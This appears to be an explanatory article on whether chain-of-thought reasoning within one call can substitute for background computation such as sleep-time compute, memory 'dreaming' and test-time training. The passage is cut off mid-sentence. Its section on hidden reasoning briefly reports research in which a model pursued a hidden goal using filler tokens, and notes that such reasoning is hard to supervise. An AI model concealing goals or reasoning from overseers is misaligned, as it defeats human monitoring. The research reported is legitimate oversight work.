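# Reasoning within a single context window versus background computation in language models

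## What runs when a language model reasons, and what runs between prompts?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces the words that follow. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on servers. Another program, such as a chat app or code editor, sends text to the server and gets text back in an exchange known as a call. During a call, newer models usually write out some intermediate reasoning before they answer, sometimes a great deal of it. Between calls, they do nothing by default. People seem to work differently, since someone who puts a problem aside may find the solution the next morning. Researchers and companies have built several systems that run a model when no user has asked for anything. Whether longer reasoning within a call could do the same job as this background work depends on what the work consists of and what counts as the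 same job. Answering either question requires some idea of what happens during a call.

### One question, answered twice

Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* has a toy example in which a program prompts a model to choose the Latin name for ants from (A) Apoidea, (B) Rhopalocera and (C) Formicidae. In the direct version, the prompt already contains the start of the reply, up to the bracket before the letter, so the model has only one letter left to write.

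Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has 42. The network then runs over them once, which is called a forward pass. The tokens go through a fixed number of layers, each of which does arithmetic on them with the model's weights, and the network then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that were set during training and normally don't change while the model is in use. Here the next token is C, and the call ends after that one token of output.

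Each layer also turns every token into a pair of vectors, a key and a value. When the network processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of earlier tokens and draws in their values in proportion to the match. This operation is called attention. A token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, and the server can keep them in memory instead of recomputing them. The stored pairs, called the KV cache, take up a lot of memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how servers manage these caches, gives about 320 KiB per token for a model with 70 billion weights. At that rate, the ant question would need about 13 MiB and a prompt of 128,000 tokens about 40 GiB.

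*PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on serving several models efficiently, puts the whole operation in one line:

$$(y, \Delta C) = F_\theta(x, C_{\text{past}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the current input, $C_{\text{past}}$ for the cache so far, $y$ for the next token and $\Delta C$ for the keys and values that this pass adds to the cache. The function has no other inputs, so it receives the number of hours since the last call, or what another user said yesterday, only if some program adds that information to $x$ as text.

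Anthropic then puts the same question to a newer model with its reasoning switched on. The visible answer is again the letter C, but the usage record shows 32 output tokens. The interface omits the reasoning text by default, but one can guess that the model identified Apoidea as bees and Rhopalocera as butterflies, leaving Formicidae as the ants. This call has two phases. During prefill, the network processes the prompt's 60 tokens together and produces the first new token. During decode, each new token becomes the input to another forward pass, and the cache grows by one entry per layer. The longer answer therefore took about 32 passes in a row, while the direct one took a single pass. No individual pass got deeper, so any gain comes from later passes building on the words from earlier ones.

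This step-by-step text is the model's chain of thought, or in-window reasoning. It hardly matters for the ants example, but on harder problems a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5. These tokens, the prompt and the answer must all fit in the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can attend to in one call. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's current models, of which a single request can generate up to 128,000.

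### Hidden reasoning still belongs to a call

The written reasoning does not show everything that happens in the model's forward passes. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess-playing models, explains that the last layer outputs a long vector, the hidden state, and that picking one word from it discards whatever else the vector held, such as a near tie between two continuations. A method called Coconut skips that step and feeds the hidden state straight back in as the next input, so the model can go through several positions before it commits to a word.

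Researchers call reasoning in a model's hidden states, rather than in written tokens, latent reasoning. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a written token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 40,960, though a model probably uses much less of that capacity. Some hidden computation needs no special method. In the experiments of *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), frontier models did useful work over filler tokens, which are fixed sequences unrelated to the task. With such filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could pursue a simple hidden goal alongside its main one.

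Latent steps and filler tokens are hard to read, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise models by reading their reasoning. But they run only between the arrival of a prompt and the last token of the reply, so they are not background computation.

### What is left when the call ends

After the program receives the letter C, the model's weights are the same as they were before the question, and answering it a thousand times would not change them. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) describe deployed models as largely static for this reason and compare them to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

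The server may keep the KV cache for a while after the call, because it can reuse the cache if the next request begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, which each use renews, or an hour at extra cost. OpenAI sets a minimum of 30 minutes on its newer models and sells a 12-hour option. Little of importance is lost when a cache expires, because another prefill with the same text and weights produces the same keys and values.

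Only text remains between prompts, and somebody has to store it. Anthropic's interface is stateless by default, so a program must send the entire history again with each request to continue a conversation. OpenAI also treats every text generation request as independent, but it offers to store the conversation for the program and saves responses for 30 days by default. The stored text stays outside the model, which has to process it again or read it from a cache every time, so OpenAI still bills all the earlier text in the chain as input. The reasoning may not carry over between turns. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 shows the reasoning tokens from one turn being discarded before the next. Anthropic removes them on its older models but keeps them by default on its recent ones.

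A language model does not keep working on a conversation between prompts. The server handles other customers' requests in the meantime. The same is true of agents, although they can appear to work continuously. An agent is a model plus a program that calls it repeatedly, each time passing along the record so far and the results of any tools it used. If the program stops calling the model, the agent stops, even in the middle of a task.

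### Where background work leaves its results

Background computation is model processing that no user request triggers and whose result a program stores for later use. A coding job that a user starts at 6 p.m. and leaves running until midnight does not count, because every model call in it serves that user's request. Background computation takes varied forms, and the most useful way to sort them is by where the result is stored and what material the process works on.

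Some systems prepare text for questions they expect. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) have the model study a document before any query arrives and save its inferences for the later call. Other systems rewrite notes between sessions, using records of past conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell this under the name "dreaming", which Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled process and OpenAI describes as a background one. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) distinguishes this offline process from the notes many agents take while they work, because those notes can draw only on the current session, whereas an offline process can compare many sessions.

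A result can also be stored in the network itself. Some architectures contain fast weights, an internal memory of fixed size that the network updates as it reads. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), the model makes several extra passes over a stretch of text to work it into the fast weights before the server clears the KV cache. A full context window triggers these passes, so they can happen in the middle of a long input. They count as background work because they happen before the question and store a result for it. Behrouz and colleagues go further and change the ordinary, lasting weights. They move recent knowledge into newly activated parameters, then train the model on data it generated itself.

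Undirected search for ideas is distinguished by the material it works on, whereas the other kinds of background computation are distinguished by where they store their results. *LLM Daydreaming*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, proposes that a model combine random pairs of stored facts and keep any interesting results. These could go into a text file or into training data.

The shared vocabulary of sleep and dreams obscures these differences. Behrouz and colleagues use "dreaming" to mean training a network, while Anthropic uses it to mean editing a set of notes. Notes have no effect until a later call loads them into its context window, where they take up space. Knowledge in the weights takes up no space there, but it is much harder to inspect or undo.

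Most of these systems also use in-window reasoning. Lin and colleagues implement their method with an ordinary prompt telling the model to draw inferences from the document and rewrite it. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job in which Claude reads an existing store of notes and past transcripts, then produces a new store. The daydreaming loop consists of two prompts, one for a brainstorm and one for a critic. In each case, a timer or another program sends the prompt, and the server runs prefill and decode to produce text, just as it did for the ant question. The function $F_\theta$ is the same at any time of day, whether a person or a scheduler sent the input. The differences are when the call happens, which text it reads, and where the program puts the output.

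Only methods that write to weights or fast weights clearly fall outside this description, because they change something that persists inside the network. For most of today's systems, then, the claim that models need to "sleep" or "think in the background" is about scheduling, storage and access to records. These can matter a great deal, but they are not evidence of a second kind of thought that a prompt cannot trigger.

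### Three tests of "substitute"

Suppose a property company has a lease on file and uses a language model as an assistant. The model could work through the lease overnight or wait until a tenant writes in at noon. Whether reasoning at noon can replace the overnight work depends on which of three tests we use.

The most lenient test is whether in-window reasoning reaches the same answers as background computation when given unlimited time. For example, a model that first sees the lease at noon passes if it reasons for an hour and names the same notice deadline that an overnight run would have found. If the background work produces only text, in-window reasoning should pass, because the noon call can begin by writing the notes that the night call would have written and then continue from them. This argument requires the lease, the notes and the reasoning to fit into one context window, and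 it doesn't cover results stored in the weights.

The equal-budget test is stricter. It requires the same answers within a latency limit or with the same total compute. For example, the assistant may have one second to answer while the tenant is on the telephone. Lee and colleagues test an extreme case in which the model gets exactly one forward pass for each token of the answer and may not write any reasoning.

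These two tests can give opposite results. OpenAI's prewarming feature, for example, adds nothing when time is unlimited but helps a lot under a budget. A program sends the lease to the server before the tenant's first message, and the server fills the KV cache without generating anything. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the keys and values of a lease at the start of the prompt are the same whether or not a question follows, so prewarming cannot improve an answer. It does shorten the wait, and reusing the cache saves money. On most of OpenAI's newer models, the first processing costs 1.25 times the ordinary input rate and each reuse costs a tenth of it, so processing the lease for ten questions costs 2.15 times the price of reading it once, instead of ten times.

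Another test is whether a system produces the same result when nobody asks for it. For example, if two clauses of a lease contradict each other and no tenant asks about them, a model that runs only when a tenant prompts it will miss the contradiction, however capable it is. A nightly job with the instruction "look for contradictions" could find it. The test therefore distinguishes a system in which the user has to know what to ask from one in which somebody else has decided in advance to spend compute checking the lease. It does not distinguish two mechanisms, because the nightly job's instruction is also a prompt.

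## What can reasoning inside one context window compute, and where does it stop?

If a problem needs more sequential steps than a network's layers can supply, a single forward pass will get it wrong, however much the model knows. Written reasoning overcomes this limit, and computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely how much computation it adds. Their theorems support the idea that reasoning after a question can replace work done before it. But the theorems make assumptions about attention and memory that real models only partly satisfy, and experiments on long documents show the difference.

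### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone has a list of instructions for swapping them by position: 1 and 2, then 2 and 4, then 4 and 5, then 1 and 4. Anyone who writes down the row after each swap can easily work out where cup A ends up.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| swap 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| swap 2 and 4 | B D C A E |
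| swap 4 and 5 | B D C E A |
| swap 1 and 4 | E D C B A |

Cup A is now in position 5. Each row depends only on the row above it and one instruction, so a model that writes out the rows needs little computation in any single pass.

A model that must answer at once has to combine the whole list within its layers. If each layer handled one swap, a network with 80 layers would run out after 80 swaps. Pairing works much better. The network merges swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement while it merges 3 and 4 into another, then merges the results, and so on. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds of merging and a million take 20. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, and the number of layers does not. Nobody knows how to track five cups with a fixed number of rounds, and most complexity theorists think it impossible. (With four cups or fewer, there is a way.)

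In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on a version of this task that allows any rearrangement of five items. Models that had to answer directly mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Models that wrote out the partial results solved the task. To test whether the extra information in training explained the difference, the researchers also trained models to predict the same partial results without receiving them back as input. Those models did not solve the task well either.

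Feeding the result back lets the model compute further because a written token enters the network again at the first layer. The KV cache doesn't do this. When the fifth layer processes a new token, it reads the fourth layer's output for earlier tokens, so no chain of computation through the cache is longer than the network is deep. Li and colleagues describe writing a token as resetting the depth to zero. They use this to explain an older finding that models gain nothing from writing a row of dots before the answer, since dots carry no result back. Filler tokens like those in the Claude Opus 4.5 experiments can allow more parallel computation, but they don't add sequential steps.

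### What the theorems establish

How much power the steps add depends on how their number grows with the length of the input, $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compare a transformer that writes $t(n)$ tokens before answering with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

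The left side means that a model that writes $t(n)$ tokens can compute anything a Turing machine can compute in $t(n)$ steps. The right side means that a Turing machine with about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory can compute anything the model can. Four cases follow.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in the class TC0 |
| about $\log n$ | at most what a machine can do with $\log n$ memory |
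| about $n$ | every task that needs a fixed number of states, such as the five cups, and some others |
| any polynomial in $n$ | exactly the problems in P |

TC0 contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates, where a gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that the majority gates are included because attention averages over many tokens. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as deciding whether a route connects two towns on a map. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help, so a few words of reasoning on a very long input may add very little.

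These results concern what some setting of the weights could do, and training may not find that setting. The positive results also assume an idealised network. Its numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text, and its attention is "hard", meaning that each token attends only to its best matches. It also uses a slightly unusual attention mask and a generalised form of the usual normalisation. The limits on what transformers can do hold without the assumptions about hard attention, masking and normalisation. Li and colleagues keep the precision constant and show that $T$ written tokens can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates, one gate per token, though they allow a different network for each input length.

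Steps provably add power to a transformer with constant precision, because without them it cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. With slowly growing precision, the claim that steps add power depends on TC0 being smaller than P. Theorists generally believe it is, but Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open in August 2026.

### The argument for substitution

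In the lease example, a call at noon can replace the overnight job by running the same procedure, $B$, before it answers. The weights and the text are the same at noon as at midnight, so the call produces the same notes, or notes from the same probability distribution if the model samples its words at random. Overnight work that produces only text therefore makes no new answers possible. The noon call also has the question in its context, so it can skip whatever is irrelevant to it.

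The argument needs four premises, though, and each of them can fail:

- The material is still available at noon, and it fits into the context window together with the notes and the reasoning, in a form that the model can use.
- There is enough time and money to run $B$ after the question arrives.
- The model picks useful steps, as the overnight procedure would have done.
- Somebody asks a question.

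The last premise needs no experiment, but the others depend on the facts.

Time is the easiest to measure. The research group Epoch AI sent long prompts to several models with reasoning switched off and timed the wait for the first word. For GPT-6 Sol, the fitted wait was 1.3 seconds at about 50,000 tokens and 17 seconds at about 850,000. Epoch AI prevented the servers from reusing a cache for most of the prompt, so a company could avoid much of this delay by prewarming. Prewarming would not remove the time for the reasoning itself, which has to happen after the question arrives unless it was done beforehand. A tenant on the telephone may not be able to wait for procedure $B$, but a lawyer who needs the answer by Friday can. Epoch AI also calculates that a request to Claude Opus 5 with 100,000 cached tokens, 1,000 new tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about 8 cents. With 900,000 cached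 tokens, the cached input alone costs 45 cents.

### Text that fits but goes unused

The current limit of about a million tokens is enough to hold many copies of a long lease, but a model may not make good use of everything in its window. Chroma, a company that sells search software, tested 18 models for its 2025 report *Context Rot* and found that their performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

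Since then the best models have become much better at finding things in long texts. One of OpenAI's tests hides eight very similar items, such as poems on the same topic, in a long text and asks for the fourth. GPT-5.5's score fell from 98.1% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 83.1% on inputs of 64,000 to 128,000, according to a comparison by the software vendor CodingFleet. The programmer Simon Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million.

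Combining information spread through a long text remains harder. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* benchmark uses long, fragmented medical records and requires the model to piece together many documents, as a person reviewing an insurance claim would. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passes 43.9% of the time. Length is probably not the only reason for the low score, since the records are also messy and specialised. But the contrast with the eight poems is consistent with Chroma's warning that simple search tests mostly measure word matching and understate the difficulty of long documents.

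Models' poor use of long inputs is a weaker argument for overnight work than it may appear, because the overnight model reads the same records with the same weights and will presumably miss the same things. It may do better if it takes short notes on each document separately, so that the final call has much less to read. But a noon call with enough time can split up the reading too.

### Why more thinking may not find the needle

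Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let's (Not) Just Put Things in Context*, argue that attention itself limits what extra reasoning can do with a long text. To compare a token with the keys of earlier ones, the network uses a vector called a query. Each comparison gives a score $z_j$, and the share of attention that token $j$ receives is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{z_\ell}}$$

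The needle is the token that holds the needed fact, and the other tokens are distractors. If $m$ distractors have attention scores within $\Delta$ of the needle's, the needle gets at most $1/(1 + m e^{-\Delta})$ of the attention. With $\Delta = 2$, the needle gets at most 42% of the attention when there are ten such distractors and less than 1% when there are a thousand, even though it still has the highest score. Bansal and colleagues call this score dilution.

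To guarantee the needle a share of $1-\varepsilon$ in a text of $T$ tokens, its score must exceed all the others by

$$\log \frac{(T-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

For a 90% share, the required gap is 9.1 at a thousand tokens and 16.0 at a million. This requirement grows only with the logarithm of the length, but a network with fixed weights is not guaranteed to produce a wider gap as the text gets longer.

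Reasoning tokens go through the same attention. Each token receives an average of the text's value vectors, weighted by attention, so a token that puts 1% of its attention on the needle passes on about 1% of the needle's content. Writing thousands of such tokens doesn't help, because they mostly pass on distractors. But if a token happens to attend strongly to the needle, later tokens can read the fact from the reasoning instead of searching for it again.

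That exception makes the result weaker than it may sound. If the model writes "check the clause on subletting", the next query may match that clause far better than the tenant's original question did. Bansal and colleagues show that reasoning cannot amplify a signal that none of its tokens picked up, but they don't show that all of its tokens must miss it. The hard attention in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction avoids the problem because the best match gets all the weight, however many distractors there are. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited steps and slowly growing precision, but this doesn't establish whether trained models come close to doing so.

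Bansal and colleagues tested it on two artificial tasks. The model has to find either a one-line bug in a code repository or the single faulty transaction in a bank log, such as a payment that leaves an account below zero. The fault stays the same while the surrounding text grows. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, found 36% of the faults in logs of 512 tokens and 1% in logs of 9,560. The average share of attention on the target fell from 0.46 to 0.04.

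Some of these failures could come from a shortage of steps rather than from dilution. The longest logs have 500 transactions, so the usual thinking budget of 8,192 tokens leaves about 16 tokens to check each one.

### Thirty-two small updates

Bansal and colleagues propose replacing additional reasoning with a brief round of training that uses the same amount of compute. They call this query-only test-time training, or qTTT. The model reads the whole input once and keeps the KV cache. The software then picks a random stretch of 128 tokens from the input, has the model predict each next token in it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It does this 32 times before the adjusted model answers.

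The updates change only the matrices that produce queries. If they also changed the keys and values, the cache would no longer be valid and the model would have to reprocess the whole input after each step. On an input of 100,000 tokens, one such step would take about as much compute as generating 120,000 tokens. With the cache fixed, the 32 updates take about as much compute as generating 8,192 thinking tokens, by the researchers' estimate for long inputs.

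To explain why this should help, Bansal and colleagues take the loss $-\log \alpha_{j^*}$, where $j^*$ is the needle, and compute how it changes with the query $q$:

$$\nabla_{q}\,\ell = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \Big( \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell k_\ell - k_{j^*} \Big)$$

Here $k_\ell$ is the key of token $\ell$ and $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. A training step moves the query against this gradient, towards the needle's key and away from the average of the keys that currently get attention. This widens the gap in scores, especially when attention is spread over many tokens.

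There is a hole in this explanation. The loss in the formula already identifies the needle, whereas the actual training predicts the next word in random stretches of text, most of which have nothing to do with the question. The case that qTTT counteracts dilution therefore rests mainly on measurements. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Task and input length | Thinking: accuracy | Thinking: attention on target | qTTT: accuracy | qTTT: attention on target |
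|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank log, 512 tokens | 36.0% | 0.46 | 28.0% | 0.42 |
| Bank log, 9,560 tokens | 1.0% | 0.04 | 8.4% | 0.25 |
| Code, 512 tokens | 50.0% | 0.64 | 45.7% | 0.58 |
| Code, 10,000 tokens | 10.0% | 0.12 | 20.2% | 0.35 |

Thinking does better on short inputs, perhaps because there is little dilution to correct. On long inputs, qTTT keeps much more attention on the target and finds more of the faults, though it still misses most of them.

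The researchers also ran two established collections of long-document tasks, LongBench-v2 and ZeroScrolls. The average scores were:

| Model | LongBench-v2: direct answer | Thinking | qTTT | ZeroScrolls: direct answer | Thinking | qTTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.4 | 26.5 | 35.1 | 18.3 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 18.4 | 23.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 | 24.1 | 30.0 | 34.6 |

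The paper's headline gains of 12.6 and 14.1 points are for the 4B model and compare qTTT with answering directly. Compared with thinking, the gains are 6.1 and 8.6 points. qTTT leads by only about 3 and 4 points over a stronger baseline, which splits the 8,192 tokens among eight shorter attempts and takes a majority vote. The researchers also used held-out examples to choose the best learning rate for each dataset, and the thinking runs got no such tuning. In their timing tables, however, the same 32 updates are equivalent to only 77 to 1,434 thinking tokens, depending on the model and the input. If those figures are right, the thinking runs scored lower than qTTT despite using more compute.

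Thinking seems to help more as models get larger. On LongBench-v2, it adds 1 point over a direct answer for the smallest model, 6.5 for the 4B model and 10 for the 8B model. In a further test, a 32B model averages about 40 with direct answers, 54 with thinking and 60 with qTTT. qTTT stays roughly 6 points ahead of thinking from 4B upwards, so it doesn't only help the weakest models. But all of these models are far smaller than the ones that can now find the right poem among a million tokens.

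qTTT complicates the substitution argument because it runs within a single request but isn't reasoning in text, and it outperforms reasoning in text at a similar budget. Its training loop needs only the document, so a server could presumably run it before any request arrives and store the adjusted query matrices. A single call could also run the whole loop if the software allowed it. The benefit seems to come from changing the weights, regardless of when that happens.

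### When reasoning lowers the score

The theorems guarantee that a useful sequence of steps exists, and in the cup experiments the researchers wrote that sequence by hand. An ordinary model has to produce its own steps, and sometimes it does worse than if it had answered directly. In Bansal and colleagues' results, thinking lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 17.1 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, and lowered the 1.7B model's score from 26 to 18 on code repositories.

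Larger models mostly avoid this. At 8B and 32B, thinking lowered scores only on summarising tasks, such as condensing a government report, and raised them on everything else, often by a lot. The 8B model's score on MuSiQue rose from 22.5 to 43.9. Summarising may be the exception because it needs good writing more than a chain of deductions. These tests compare a fixed thinking budget with no thinking, so they don't show at what length reasoning starts to lower scores.

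Reasoning also adds to the text that attention has to search. Adding 8,192 tokens of reasoning to a 100,000-token input raises the required gap in scores by less than 0.1, which hardly matters. Adding them to an 8,000-token input roughly doubles the text and raises the required gap by 0.7.

How a model divides its token budget can matter more than the size of the budget. Bansal and colleagues split 8,192 tokens among several attempts by Qwen3-4B and took a majority vote. On LongBench-v2, eight attempts averaged 36.6, compared with 33.5 for one long chain with the same budget. Thirty-two attempts averaged 19.8, worse than answering directly, possibly because 256 tokens per attempt were too few to make useful progress.

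None of this favours background work in itself. A model that picks poor steps when answering a prompt will also pick poor steps in the background, unless someone gives it a better instruction, and that instruction would work just as well in the original prompt.

### Continuing in a fresh window

A long coding session can fill even a large context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes the work so far and the software starts a new window with the summary in place of the full record. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, compacts by default before reaching 272,000 tokens, although the GPT-5.6 models accept 1.05 million. OpenAI charges twice the normal rate for input beyond 272,000 tokens.

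Whether a model can continue a task after compaction depends on how much of the past the task still requires. A model can track the five cups through a million swaps because only the latest row matters, and a summary of five letters records it. But suppose a model with a one-million-token window has to check whether two ledgers of three million tokens each are identical. When it starts on the second ledger, all it has of the first is a summary that fits in the window. There are far more possible ledgers than possible summaries, so some different ledgers must produce the same summary. The model cannot tell those ledgers apart, however long it reasons afterward.

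Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, generalise this. They consider a model with a fixed window and fixed precision that reads its input once and summarises whenever the window fills. However long it runs, it can solve only problems that need a constant amount of memory. They note that most proofs of transformers' computational power, including those of Merrill and Sabharwal and Li and colleagues, let the window grow with the text, which no deployed model can do. In practice the constant is very large, because a million tokens can hold a great deal, so the limit matters when a task depends on details from far more text than fits in the window.

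*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) shows that the window limits memory but not time. If the model can write any number of tokens, a window of length $s$, at least as long as the input, lets it solve exactly those problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to $s$. The model does this by repeatedly copying whatever is still needed to the end of the text before it leaves the window. This is very slow, and a computation with a million steps and a thousand memory cells could take on the order of a billion tokens.

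Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with OpenAI software that compacts long conversations and preserves the model's reasoning between requests. With the benchmark's default software, the same model scored 62.7% at a higher cost. The comparison does not separate the effect of compaction from that of preserved reasoning, but it shows that the way a program manages context can greatly affect a model's score.

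OpenAI acknowledges that a summary may leave out why an earlier fix failed or how a component behaves. With GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an experimental version of Codex that keeps notes from one window to the next and can search the earlier windows, including for details missing from the notes. OpenAI planned to make this option the default for Astra within weeks. The design fits the theory well, since Cui and colleagues cite an earlier construction in which a fixed model that can read from and write to an outside memory can compute anything a Turing machine can. With such a memory, a model comparing the two ledgers could go back to the first one and check it line by line.

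## How much of the work can be done before the question arrives?

Given enough time, a model call at noon can do everything an overnight job would have done with the same lease. But a company that wants to answer tenants quickly would like to do as much of that reasoning as possible the night before, when nobody knows what the question will be. It can only move the reasoning that doesn't depend on the question. In April 2025, Lin and colleagues measured how much useful work a model can do in advance on mathematics problems and a software task.

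### A problem without its last sentence

One example problem comes from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four counters from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. During the offline phase, the model receives only these rules. Later, it is asked for how many stack sizes from 1 to 2024 Bob can force a win.

The rules are enough to work out who wins from any stack. With one or four counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With two left, that player has to take one and leave the last one for the opponent. Working upwards gives this table:

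| Counters left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | wins | loses | wins | wins | loses | wins | loses | wins | wins | loses |

The player to move loses whenever the number of counters leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 5. Alice moves first, so Bob wins from exactly those stacks. A model with this pattern in its notes only has to count the matching numbers up to 2024. There are 404 with remainder 0 and 405 with remainder 2, so the answer is 809. Without the notes, the model has to find the pattern while the user waits. But the notes can't contain the answer itself unless the model happens to guess the limit of 2024, and they would be useless for a question about how long the game can last.

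Lin and colleagues write ordinary reasoning as

$$T_B(q, c) \to a$$

where $c$ is the context, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer, $T$ the reasoning method and $B$ its budget. Sleep-time compute splits this into two steps:

$$S(c) \to c' \quad \text{and later} \quad T_b(q, c') \to a$$

The offline step $S$ reads only the context $c$ and writes a new version, $c'$, that includes the model's inferences. The later call reads $c'$ instead of $c$ and has a budget $b$ far below $B$.

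In the experiments, $S$ is an ordinary prompt with two functions. One replaces the notes with a new version, and the model may call it up to ten times. The other ends the session. For AIME problems, the prompt says that the rest of the problem will come later and instructs the model to predict how it might continue. When the question arrives, the prompt for the shortest answers instructs the model to rely on the notes without recomputing anything in them, so an error in the notes is likely to carry over into the answer. The prompt for the longest answers instructs the model to recheck any number it takes from the notes.

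To build the test sets, the researchers split existing problems just before the last sentence. They used 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and 7,500 harder variants of grade-school word problems from GSM-Symbolic. A few AIME problems have only one sentence, which leaves nothing to prepare. In most of the others, nearly all the information comes before the split and is available offline. A tenant's question may be harder to prepare for, because the answer can depend on something the lease doesn't contain, such as the day the heating broke.

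### What preparation saved

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the grade-school problems, and o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on the AIME problems. The newest of these models dates from February 2025. For each model, they varied how much it wrote after the question and compared its accuracy with and without prepared notes. On both sets, models with notes needed about a fifth as many test-time tokens to reach the same accuracy. This count excludes the tokens used to write the notes, so the result applies to waiting time, not total compute.

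More offline work raised accuracy further at a similar test-time budget, by up to 13% on the grade-school problems and up to 18% on AIME. For the grade-school problems, the model wrote several sets of notes in parallel and received all of them later. For AIME, the researchers raised the model's reasoning effort during the offline phase.

A model could also use extra compute without a longer wait by making many short attempts in parallel. Lin and colleagues compared sleep-time compute with a generous version of this method, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, although in real use someone would have to pick out the right one. Sleep-time compute still generally did better at the same number of test-time tokens.

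To test whether the notes helped only because the question was easy to guess, the researchers gave the model the context alone and had it answer whichever question it thought most likely. The model did far worse this way than with sleep-time compute, so the notes must mostly have helped with questions it could not simply have answered in advance.

### Where preparation didn't help

The advantage of preparation disappeared on the grade-school problems when the models could write at length after the question. At the highest budgets, plain test-time reasoning did slightly better. Lin and colleagues suggest that irrelevant material in the prepared notes distracts the model. This would also explain why five parallel sets of notes generally worked better than ten. On AIME, o1 gained little from preparation at any budget.

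The software test was closer to ordinary work. It used 33 changes that developers had made to two open-source programs. Each change added a feature and touched at least three files. Before seeing the request, the agent could read related changes to the same program and explore the code. The researchers checked whether it edited the same files as the developers had. At low budgets, preparation cut test-time tokens by a factor of up to about 1.5. At high budgets, the agent without preparation did better, mainly because it edited fewer files that it should have left alone. This is weak evidence in either direction, because there were only 33 examples and the score didn't measure whether the code worked.

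The losses at high budgets fit the argument that preparation substitutes for reasoning done after the question arrives. Preparation helps most when the later call has too little time to do the same work.

### Attempts to repeat it

Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, tried to reproduce one of the published results as a side check for a study of agents that rewrite their memories each night. Accuracy was 0.19 without sleep-time compute and 0.31 with it. The published values, which Zou read off a graph, were 0.05 and 0.36.

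The check points in the same direction but is too incomplete to confirm much. Out of 100 problems, only 53 gave a gradable answer without sleep-time compute and 59 with it, because the other requests timed out or hit server errors. About 10 answers were correct without it and 18 with it, a difference that could be chance. The failures may also have skewed the comparison, because timeouts probably hit the problems that need the most reasoning, and losing those would raise the measured accuracy. Zou concludes that the setup has not been confirmed to match a published number.

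*IdleSpec* (2026) used sleep-time compute as a baseline for agents waiting on a tool, with small models from 2026. Sleep-time compute left Gemma4-E4B's average score almost unchanged and lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 33.2 to 29.4. The agents had to anticipate the tool's output, which may be much harder to guess than the end of a maths problem.

Neither test shows how much preparation would help a current frontier model on the original problems. If a model already solves nearly all of them, preparation could still save tokens but could hardly improve accuracy.

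### How many questions pay for a night's work

Offline work costs the same whether one tenant writes in or fifty do. Suppose the overnight run uses $S$ tokens, and each answer takes $B$ tokens without notes and $b$ with them. A token that a user has to wait for may cost more than one that can run at any time, so let it cost $t$ times as much. For $N$ questions, the cost is $NtB$ without preparation and $S + Ntb$ with it. Preparation is cheaper when

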